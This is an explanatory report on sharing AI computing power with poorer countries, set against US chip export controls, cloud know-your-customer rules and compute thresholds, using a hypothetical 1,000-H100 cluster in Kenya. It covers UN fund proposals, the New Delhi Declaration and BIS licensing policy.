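# Sharing AI computing power with poorer countries under export controls, cloud customer checks and compute thresholds

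## Computing power, where it is, and how rules measure it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, and a few countries hold most of them. Governments and United Nations bodies have made compute-sharing pledges, which are public commitments to widen poorer countries' access to compute through hardware, remote access, credits or money. The United States restricts who may buy advanced chips and who may rent them from abroad, and lawmakers in several places have adopted or proposed duties for cloud providers and for developers of very large models. The pledges and the rules concern the same chips, so a donor that wants to give a university in Nairobi or Khartoum access to them has to deal with both. How much the two conflict depends a good deal on where the chips are and what exactly a rule measures.

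### Chips, data centres and cloud rental

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a network by repeatedly running data through it and correcting the weights a little each time. Once the network works well enough, they deploy it, and each answer or translation then takes a much smaller amount of calculation, called inference. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built for drawing images on screens, does thousands at once. AI researchers adopted GPUs in the early 2010s for this reason.

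The American company Nvidia leads the market for AI chips. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), a guide from a research group that tracks AI hardware. A large training run can use thousands of them for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so operators house them together in data centres, which are buildings with a large power supply, cooling, and fast cabling between the machines.

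Many people who use such chips rent them from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google, which buys and installs the hardware. The customer opens an account, picks the location where the work should run, uploads code and data over the internet, pays for the time, and downloads the finished model as a file. A researcher in Dhaka can therefore have full use of a chip in Virginia without the chip crossing a border. Cloud credits are prepaid rental time, so a donor can give compute without shipping anything.

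### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Rules target chips partly because a chip can be in only one place at a time, while the other technical inputs to AI are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name three technical inputs, data, algorithms and compute, all of which need skilled people. Datasets, algorithms and trained models are information, so anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost, and the first holder keeps the original.

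Compute has four important properties because it is physical and hard to make. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of chips, which draw a great deal of electricity. Compute is excludable because a seller can refuse to ship chips and a cloud provider can close an account. It is quantifiable because chips have known peak speeds and operators can count them and report the hours used. Finally, few firms can produce it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), estimates that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and it depends on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for its most advanced lithography machines.

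Because compute can be counted and access to it can be denied, a ministry can withhold it, but can also hand it out far more easily than know-how. These properties don't favour restriction over sharing. Sastry and colleagues write that control over compute can be used to redistribute AI development across countries as well as to enforce prohibitions.

In practice the four properties are matters of degree. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China through 2025. (The unit converts other chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. So exclusion is incomplete, and the wide range suggests that chips are hard to count once they leave legitimate channels. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* infers the total from reports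 of chips leaving the supply chain and reports of chips on sale inside China.

Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given result, and that some narrow but dangerous models may need little compute. They still recommend leaving small-scale compute out of governance entirely. This recommendation matters for compute-sharing because a cluster that is large for a group of universities can be tiny by industry standards.

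### Where the chips are

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the first attempt to map rentable AI compute worldwide. Their map dates from October 2023 and is no longer current. They went through the websites and customer interfaces of six big cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They listed every "cloud region", a group of connected data centres in one area, and noted which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent there. They also interviewed ten experts, three of them from the providers.

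The census found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs. China had 27 of the GPU regions, the United States had 22, and the rest of the world had 52. The H100, the newest chip in the census, was available in only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

The researchers sorted countries into three categories by chip type. The 17 countries in the "Compute North", including the United States and China, hosted the H100 or its 2020 predecessor, the A100, both of which are suitable for training models. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had nothing newer than the V100 of 2017, which is adequate for running models but slow for training them. This group included Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Taiwan, even though TSMC makes the advanced chips in Taiwan. All other countries were in the "Compute Desert", with no GPUs to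 rent from the six providers. South Africa was the only African country with any cloud region. The paper places all lower-middle-income and low-income countries in the Desert, following a classification by the International Monetary Fund. Under the World Bank's classification, however, India is an exception because it is lower-middle-income but in the Compute North.

The census counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen GPUs counted the same as one with tens of thousands. It also left out Google's own AI chips, private clusters and government supercomputers, so a "Desert" country may well have had some GPUs, for example at a university. Providers keep their chip counts secret, but the experts thought these would show an even larger American lead.

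Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that export controls can explain why nobody offered H100s for rent in China, but not why most other countries also had older chips. Their interviews suggested an economic reason: providers put their best training hardware where the first big developers were, and customers elsewhere could send their jobs there without losing much speed. Distance matters more for inference, because a voice assistant responds with an annoying delay if its server is an ocean away. This may be why the older chips had spread more evenly. This evidence predates the newest US rules.

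More recent figures measure the chips themselves. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on the study, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, because many of the Chinese chips are weaker models. Ownership is concentrated too, with five American companies holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

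A machine's location does not determine who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) includes this caveat with its country rankings, since customers can use many of the systems remotely. Researchers in a country without a data centre may still have access to good chips, but they depend on a foreign company that is subject to the laws of both its home country and the country where its data centre is located.

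### Two units: TPP for chips, FLOP for work

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied. Including bit length puts calculations of different precision on one scale. For example, a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP at both bit lengths. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

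Brochure speeds need some care here. Nvidia's chips have a feature called sparsity, which skips part of the multiplication when enough of the numbers are zero, and NVIDIA describes it as doubling the standard rate. The US rules use the speed without it. For the H100 in its faster "SXM" version, the specifications in Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, from a German university computing service, give 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, and therefore 1,979 trillion without:

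- at 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP
- at 16 bits: 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The slower H100, which comes as a plug-in card, works out at about 12,100.

By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. Nvidia's published specifications for the fastest version of the B300 list about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, or 40,000 TPP, and about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations, or 60,000 TPP. The higher TPP figure is the one that counts, so a B300 has nearly four times the TPP of an H100, and about 265 B300s would match the TPP of a thousand H100s.

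TPP leaves out a good deal, including memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP, but its memory is larger and faster, which makes it noticeably better at running large models.

The second unit counts work done. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part, and the total number of FLOP in a training run is the usual measure of its size. (Specification sheets also use "FLOPS" for operations per second, which is a speed.) TPP relates to FLOP roughly as an engine's power relates to the distance a car has covered. To find the total, one needs to know how long the chips ran and how hard:

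total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of the peak achieved

An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run training job, performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. At that rate, it would need some 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, one of the training thresholds in European Union law.

### Four points at which a rule can act

The rules first apply when a chip is sold or shipped. The exporter has to know the chip's total processing performance (TPP), its destination and its buyer.

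A rule can also apply to renting chips remotely, in which case the provider has to work out whether a given customer may use them. The rule can depend on the machines' combined power as well as the power of each chip. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access, for instance, has a limit of 12 million TPP.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a cloud provider to establish who its customers are, who owns them, and sometimes what they do with the service. A provider can hardly apply a ban on particular customers without checking identities, though the check itself bars nobody.

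Finally, a rule can apply to the model. The developer is then responsible for complying, and the rule is based on the FLOP used to train the model, regardless of who owned the chips.

One project can fall under all four kinds of rules. Suppose a university consortium imports chips, gives a hospital in another country remote access to them, and keeps records on the hospital, which uses the chips to train a model. An export licence for the chips does not necessarily allow the hospital to use them, and the consortium still has to check who the hospital is even if the model is small.

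Recent US government documents may use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" to mean ordinary AI, not the hypothetical machine that surpasses the best human minds. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, tells federal agencies to use these terms for AI in official communications and non-statutory documents (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

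### The example cluster

A hypothetical cluster helps compare the rules. A donor pays for 1,000 Nvidia H100s, of the faster version, in a data centre in Kenya. A consortium of Kenyan universities runs the cluster and opens it over the internet to institutions in six countries, chosen because the rules treat them differently: Kenya, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Sudan, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The last three are in Country Group D:5, the US export rules' list of arms-embargoed countries. None of the six had a cloud region in the 2023 census. The cluster's combined TPP is about 15.8 million. It would add about one part in 17,000 to the world's stock of AI compute, which equals 17.1 million H100s by an estimate Stanford HAI published in 2026.

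## What the compute-sharing pledges promise

Since 2024, governments and UN officials have produced several texts about helping poorer countries with AI, and most of them mention compute. None of the main texts obliges anyone to supply chips, cloud time or the money to buy them, which matters to a donor planning the example cluster. The texts differ a good deal in how specific they are and who backs them, and this affects how far anyone can hold a chip-exporting country to its word.

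### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The idea of a dedicated fund comes from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023. In September 2024 the group recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The money would help countries understand what AI could do for them, adapt and build models for local needs, and take part in international projects. According to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the group judged that no existing fund had the scale and mandate for this. UN pools such as the Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund struggled to raise private money, had little AI expertise, and did not always fund recipients outside the UN system.

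Governments responded the same month in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted as an annex to a resolution. *Objective 5.9*, a page of the UN's progress tracker, reproduces the Compact's paragraph on paying for AI capacity. In it, member states stress the importance of more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", and ask the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". They asked him to take the advisory body's proposed fund into account, but did not agree to create it. The only deadline was for his list of options, due in September 2025. The tracker marks the item "Completed" because he submitted the list.

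Guterres's United Nations report of July 2025 (A/79/966) is the most detailed of the texts. It proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, which could raise a group of the least-equipped countries by one level on a five-level scale of "AI maturity" within two to four years. Governments and philanthropies would supply most of the money, and recipients could get it as ordinary grants or in instalments tied to results. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipients' representatives and others would guide the fund, and independent technical panels would assess its investments. The fund could close once it had met its goals.

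The report also has several ideas for raising money, borrowed mostly from global health:

- Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Guterres compares this to the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a health agency. The comparison is generous, because passengers have to pay the ticket charge and the platforms could stop donating whenever they liked.
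- Donors could back "AI development bonds", modelled on the bonds that finance vaccines. Donor countries sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and the programme gets its money at once.
- Creditor countries could cancel debt if the debtor invests the same amount in AI capacity. The conditions might include setting up a minimum of computing infrastructure.

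Of these, the bonds are the clearest example of a promise a donor could not simply drop. But the donor would be promising only money, so the programme would still have to find someone willing and able to sell it chips.

The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable, meaning that they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. The fund would start with countries mostly from these groups. If it served all 92 equally, each would get roughly $11 million to $33 million over the whole period to cover skills, data and models as well as compute. The chips in the example cluster alone would cost tens of millions of dollars, and the building would cost extra. A thousand H100s need very roughly 1.5 megawatts, including servers and cooling. Narayanan and Danish, in a South Centre policy brief of May 2026, cite industry estimates of $5–6 million per megawatt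 at the low end in Asia, and costs in Africa that can be 10–20% above the world average. So the fund could not have bought every vulnerable country a cluster of this size, and Guterres does not suggest that it should.

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the target for the fund was $3 billion, the top of his earlier range. He said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the UN News article *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). He listed affordable computing power among the needs, along with skills, data and "inclusive ecosystems", but did not say how much of the money would go to it.

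### How much compute is a minimum?

The five steps of the ladder are tiers 0 to 4, and each has a description of the compute a country at that stage would typically have:

- **Tier 0, "AI nascent":** little computing power, with unreliable internet and electricity
- **Tier 1, "AI experimenters":** basic equipment in universities or government institutions
- **Tier 2, "AI ready":** mid-scale resources, such as a national data centre or a high-performance cluster
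- **Tier 3, "AI-enabled":** national computing platforms and access to advanced cloud systems
- **Tier 4, "AI developers":** significant domestic compute, in countries that develop large general-purpose models

To get from tier 0 to tier 1, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity: some skills, compute, data and models, along with a national AI strategy and some international collaboration. He expects this minimum to be about the same size everywhere at first, but the United Nations report never states the size, whether in chips, hours of use or FLOP. Nobody can therefore check whether a programme provides the minimum, or compare the minimum with the limits in export rules and AI laws.

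The intended uses are for officials to try out AI in public services, universities to train students, and developers to reuse models that others have already trained. Adapting an existing model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, so a few dozen good chips might well be enough for a small country. The example cluster fits the description of tier 2 better, though it would serve six countries.

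Guterres thinks the most practical start for countries in the two lowest tiers may be a small amount of local compute "supplemented by cloud-based solutions", paid for by aid, philanthropy or their own budgets. Machines inside these countries would come later, as their economies and skills grow. Companies could also donate compute credits, which a matching service would direct to countries that asked for them. The poorest countries would then rent much of their compute from abroad, so rules about remote access could affect them at least as much as rules about shipping chips.

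Gifts made through the matching service are supposed to follow each recipient's national AI strategy, but 84% of the least developed countries had none in 2024, compared with 59% of all UN members. A country without a strategy could presumably still ask for credits, but it would have more trouble showing what they were for.

The report never mentions export controls and attributes the shortage of compute to a lack of money, electricity and skills. This fits the economic explanation that Lehdonvirta and colleagues heard for the uneven distribution of cloud regions. But it leaves the fund with no plan for cases where a recipient has the money but the supplier cannot get the licence it needs.

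### The New Delhi Declaration and the Charter

The AI Impact Summit's declaration has far broader support. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Of the six countries that would use the example cluster, the list includes Kenya and Bangladesh but not Nigeria, Sudan, Haiti or the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

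In the strongest sentence of the Declaration's section on "democratizing AI resources", the endorsers "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources" that all countries need to develop and use AI. "Resources" could mean chips, but also data or models, and the sentence doesn't commit anyone to providing access to them.

The endorsers then "take note of" a second document, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. They describe it as a "voluntary and non-binding framework" to promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation "while respecting national laws". The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "take note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval in its own texts. The Declaration is not a UN document, but negotiators from the same foreign ministries wrote it and would have known this usage.

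The episode notes to *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026) therefore go too far in stating that the summit adopted the Charter in its final declaration. Saurabh Garg, an Indian official, chaired the working group of more than 30 countries behind the Charter. The Charter has far fewer supporters than the Declaration, though accounts differ on the number. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports 22 countries, while *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 countries and international organisations. Neither source names them. Countries that endorsed the Declaration, including the United States, have not necessarily endorsed the Charter.

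Garg's group also proposed a platform called MAITRI, where governments and researchers could find compute, datasets, models and trained people. This would come closest to actual compute-sharing. MAITRI was still a proposal in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Collaborative AI Network* (2026), and in May Garg said the real work was only beginning.

The large figures at the summit were for computing capacity in India, which is useful to Indian researchers but does not commit any compute to other countries. Asianet Newsable reports more than $200 billion of expected investment, including $110 billion over seven years from the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries. India had already provided over 38,000 GPUs under its national AI programme and was about to add 20,000. Thirteen AI developers, among them Amazon and OpenAI, also signed commitments. As Singh and colleagues describe them,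 the companies agreed to publish data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages. The commitments did not include providing compute, even for Amazon, which is a cloud provider. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", which seems fair.

Climate diplomacy uses the same cautious wording. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, written for COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey, calls "inclusive access to finance, data, computing capacity and skills" essential if all countries are to use AI for climate action. But the signatories also affirm that the pledge's objectives "create no new obligations" and that national legislation governs how they carry them out.

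### China's offers

China has made AI capacity-building a regular part of its diplomacy with poorer countries, and it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the subject in July 2024. Two years later it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 signatory countries according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Membership does not in itself give a country chips, though, and Mills gives no figure for compute.

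On 5 July 2026, AI centres from several continents founded another initiative, a UN-backed network for AI capacity-building, in Geneva. It has members from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). The university, in Shanghai, hosts the Chinese member, so this is a participant's account. The UN's digital technology office promoted the network, and centres from China, Senegal, India and other countries led the preparations. Representatives of Kenya, Ethiopia, Germany, Brazil, the African Union and others signed the cooperation framework at the ceremony. The university does not name the United States among the signatories.

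Guterres had suggested such a network in A/79/966, so this part of his report was acted on. The members plan to develop courses and to promote "open computing" and open data infrastructure. Fudan University does not explain what open computing will involve, who will own the machines or how many there will be. So far its centre has mainly offered training. It has taught on an AI capacity-building workshop and a course on industrial AI for countries in China's Belt and Road programme, and it runs a visiting-scholar scheme.

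China may well have made larger offers to individual governments, since such deals are often private. Whether Chinese chips could replace American ones is a separate question from what China has publicly promised.

### What had arrived by late 2026

The texts with the most supporters contain the fewest figures. The proposed fund has a figure and a rough timetable, but no government has to pay for it. The table compares the main promises.

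| Text | Who promises, and for whom | Form | Amount and timing | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, paragraph on AI finance (2024) | UN members, for developing countries | Request for financing options | No amount; options due by September 2025 | Non-binding; any financing is voluntary |
| Global Fund for AI (A/79/966 in 2025, target in 2026) | No committed donor in either text; mainly for tier 0 and tier 1 countries | Money for skills, data, models and compute; a separate service for gifts such as credits | $1–3 billion, later $3 billion; two to four years | Voluntary; no provision on export controls |
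| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 90 countries and two organisations, for "all countries" | Recognition that access to AI resources matters | None | Non-binding; respects national sovereignty |
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI (2026) | 22 countries, or 25 countries and organisations | Framework for access to basic AI resources | None reported | Voluntary; the Declaration adds "respecting national laws" |
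| UN-backed capacity network (2026) | AI centres from 19 countries and organisations, for developing countries | Courses, open computing, open data | None reported | Cooperation framework |

The Global Fund on AI did not exist when governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks for more finance for AI infrastructure, "including through the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI". It is unclear whether any government or company has put money into the fund since then.

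Other announcements have been much larger. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion fund, twenty times Guterres's target. The United Nations report warns that several of the announcements did not identify where the money would come from. Many also cover only one country or region. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere would have no guarantee of support from any of the recent announcements. Ten of these, including Haiti, are least developed countries.

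By late 2026, the pledges had produced some training, a network, a new organisation and many meetings. None of the sources reports that a pledge had given a researcher in another country any chip time. The record is incomplete, because donors also run smaller projects of their own, and the summit texts were less than a year old. Still, it suggests that a shortage of money and organisation would have delayed the pledges even without export rules.

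The South Centre also clearly puts money and skills first. In a two-page statement, it makes seven requests, including finance, more partnerships between developing countries, open-source AI, control over national data, and a real part in setting standards. It wants governments to move from declarations to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", and it argues that access to AI is of little use to people who lack the skills to use it. None of the requests is about export controls, but a statement this short leaves a lot out, so this does not prove that controls are unimportant to the South Centre's members.

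The next formal opportunity to argue this point is the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, planned for 2027.

### Can a pledge conflict with an export rule?

If the US government refused a licence for chips meant for a university in Sudan, it would not be breaking a compute-sharing pledge in law. In the usual strict sense, two legal rules conflict when someone cannot obey both, for instance because a treaty requires a shipment that a statute forbids. An American official can refuse the licence and still comply with every word of the New Delhi Declaration.

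There are several reasons for this, each sufficient on its own. The Declaration is not binding. Even if it were, its endorsers only recognise that access is important and do not promise to supply chips. Where the Declaration mentions the Charter, it adds that national laws take precedence, which includes export laws. A/79/966 has no such condition, but it does not need one because it is a list of options that Guterres submitted to the General Assembly.

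A legal conflict could more easily arise from a contract. A donor that signs an agreement to deliver a thousand H100s to a university in Nairobi by a certain date is legally bound to do so. If the supplier then cannot get a licence it needs, someone will be in breach unless the contract excuses the failure. Suppliers of controlled goods normally insist on a clause that does. The university would then have neither the chips nor a claim for damages, so it would be wise to ask for the agreement to include an alternative, such as cloud time or the money.

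A formal conflict with export controls is easier to find in trade law than in the compute-sharing pledges. The main World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on goods generally forbids members to restrict exports through licences, but it has an exception for essential security interests. China began a WTO dispute over the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States relies on the security exception. The dispute does not depend on any pledge to share compute.

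One of the seven requests in the South Centre statement is that technology transfer "should be mandated". A future treaty that required its members to transfer AI hardware, with no exception for security, could conflict with an export rule, so the large chip-exporting countries would be unlikely to sign it.

In a conflict of purpose, by contrast, a government can obey the rule and still defeat the aim of the pledge, or make it slower and more expensive to achieve. The likelihood of this depends on the form of the pledge. Chip export rules don't affect money until someone tries to spend it on controlled hardware. Credits can run into rules on remote access and identity checks, and donated machines can run into rules on shipping. Courses on how to use AI rarely raise any of these problems, which may be part of the reason donors have delivered more training than compute.

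The disagreement about purpose is real, because sharing can carry risks. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing resources such as compute, widening access to finished AI systems, and sharing the financial proceeds. It warns that some of these options could raise security concerns and increase certain global risks, and suggests that interested governments might start low-risk forms of sharing at once and negotiate the rest. On this view, a state can sincerely want poorer countries to benefit from AI and still object to sending them the most powerful chips.

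A government that praises wider access while preventing it can be accused of inconsistency, even if its promise was voluntary and no court would hear the case. Exporting countries knew what their own rules were when they chose to endorse a text about access for "all countries". The United States had declined to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris in 2025, as Singh and colleagues note. Its support for the New Delhi text was therefore a deliberate step, which it cannot easily treat as a formality.

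The charge applies more to some endorsers than to others. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs includes most of the countries that matter in the chip trade: the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It does not include Taiwan, where TSMC is based, or Malaysia, which has a large chip packaging and testing industry. The Dutch and Japanese controls mainly cover chipmaking machines, which university consortiums are not trying to buy. South Korea matters mainly for memory. The United States differs because it licenses exports of the finished chips that the example cluster would use.

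Even the United States could argue that it is keeping to the wording. It could refuse to ship chips to a country and still support access by letting researchers there rent computing time, paying for their training, or allowing them to download models. Critics would then have to argue that the substitute was inadequate, which is harder than pointing to a contradiction. If the United States closed these routes too, and had no particular reason to fear that a given university would misuse or resell the computing power, its conduct would plainly be inconsistent with the Declaration. The Declaration refers to "all countries", even though a licensing officer may have good reasons to treat Kenya and Sudan differently.

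## Shipping chips to poorer countries under US export rules

The chips in the example cluster normally need no US export licence to go to Kenya. If the consortium built its data centre in Brazil or the Democratic Republic of the Congo instead, the same thousand H100s would need a licence, and the US would probably refuse the Congolese application. The outcome depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going and where the buyer has its headquarters.

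### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which sort goods into numbered classes. Advanced AI chips are in class 3A090, and computers containing them are mostly in 4A090.

A chip falls into the upper tier of 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has enough processing power per square millimetre of silicon. Without this second test, a manufacturer could escape the rule by dividing one large chip into several small ones. A lower tier covers some weaker data-centre chips.

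The faster H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main limit. The A100, from 2020, is just over the limit at about 5,000. The V100, from 2017, is the best chip that Lehdonvirta and colleagues found for rent in the "Compute South". It has a TPP of about 2,000 and is outside both tiers, so a donor could send V100s to many places where H100s would need a licence. But matching the TPP of one H100 would take about eight V100s, which would use more than three times as much electricity.

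### Why the rules cover chips made abroad

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a server can travel from an Asian factory to Nairobi without passing through the United States. American rules still apply to it because of the "foreign direct product" rule. The version for advanced computing makes a foreign-made item subject to US regulations if it meets a product test and a destination test. An item meets the product test, roughly, if its maker relied on American technology, software or equipment, as every leading chip factory does. The destination test covers the whole world, and the rule of November 2026 did not change that, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

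So a donor cannot avoid the regulations by ordering from a dealer in Taipei or Dubai. A chip that is subject to the regulations may not need a licence, but BIS can require one.

The regulations still apply to a chip after its first delivery. An *export* is a shipment out of the United States, a *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an *in-country transfer* is a change of user or use within a foreign country. If the Kenyan consortium later sent fifty of its servers to a partner in Khartoum, that would be a reexport to Sudan, and the consortium itself would need the licence.

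### Destination and headquarters

For a new shipment, the exporter applies for the licence. This is usually the chip company or server maker, not the university that wants the machines. BIS decides together with other departments, including State, Defense and Energy. The review policy for each kind of application is a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review, which starts from neither presumption. Officials grant the licence under a presumption of approval unless they find a reason not to, while under a presumption of denial the applicant has to persuade them to grant it.

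Whether exporters need a destination licence depends on the country where the chips will be. BIS sorts countries into groups, and three matter for advanced chips: D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). Groups D:2 (nuclear concerns) and D:3 (chemical and biological concerns) do not trigger a chip licence, so exporters do not need one for Taiwan, which is in D:3.

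Exporters can also need a licence because of where the buyer is headquartered, wherever the chips are going. Since 17 November 2023, they have needed one to supply any company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from buying chips through subsidiaries abroad. Exporters later asked whether the requirement still applied, because it had become linked to a worldwide licensing rule that BIS had stopped enforcing. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it does, for every destination outside the United States.

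The guidance was aimed at Chinese companies, but the wording covers every country in D:5. If a Sudanese university that had fled the war set up a campus in Nairobi and ordered H100s, it would presumably count as headquartered in Sudan, and its supplier would need a licence. A Kenyan university could buy the same chips without one. The outcome is less clear if a Congolese university became a part-owner of the Kenyan consortium. The consortium would still have its headquarters in Kenya, and a minority owner is not obviously a parent company, but a careful supplier would want to see the founding documents.

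### The worldwide licence of January 2025

The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any country, unless an exception applied. BIS reasoned that every export of advanced AI, even to a trustworthy buyer in an allied country, adds some risk of theft or diversion. It also cited press reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement.

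Alongside the restrictions, BIS used language similar to that of a compute-sharing pledge. It wrote that people could not enjoy the full economic and social benefits of AI unless approved organisations abroad could obtain large quantities of chips. It also mentioned the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

According to the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), a small group of close allies would have had nearly free access, while more than 120 other countries would have had national caps. The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders had their own exception, and approved data centres had separate limits. The example cluster would have used 2% of Kenya's cap. The cap itself would therefore not have been a problem for most poor countries for years, but the paperwork and the signal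 that their access was rationed could have been.

In May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. As late as April 2026, Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) described the chips as subject to a worldwide licence requirement that the government had chosen not to enforce outside certain country groups. A supplier shipping to Kenya was therefore relying on an announcement that officials could have withdrawn.

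### The position since 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the worldwide requirement when it came into force on 19 November. On paper, the rule relaxes controls for Kenya, Nigeria and most of Africa, although news coverage was mostly about its new restrictions.

The rule restored the older licence requirements for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS had kept enforcing in the meantime. It then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are in none of the three groups. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule separately controls remote access to data centres that supply a lot of computing power to customers from D:5 countries or Macau.

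The rule is "interim final", meaning that it already binds exporters, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed work on the rule and wrote its text. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

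A licence requirement can mean a delay or a near-certain refusal, so the review policy matters as much as the list of countries:

- **D:5 countries and Macau:** presumption of denial, with an exception for certain chips going to China and Macau.
- **Buyers headquartered in D:5 or Macau but located elsewhere:** presumption of denial.
- **D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5:** when BIS introduced these licences in 2023, it set a presumption of approval, unless a company from D:5 or Macau was behind the purchase. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote this part of the regulations, so exporters should take the present standard from § 742.6(b)(10) and not from older guides.
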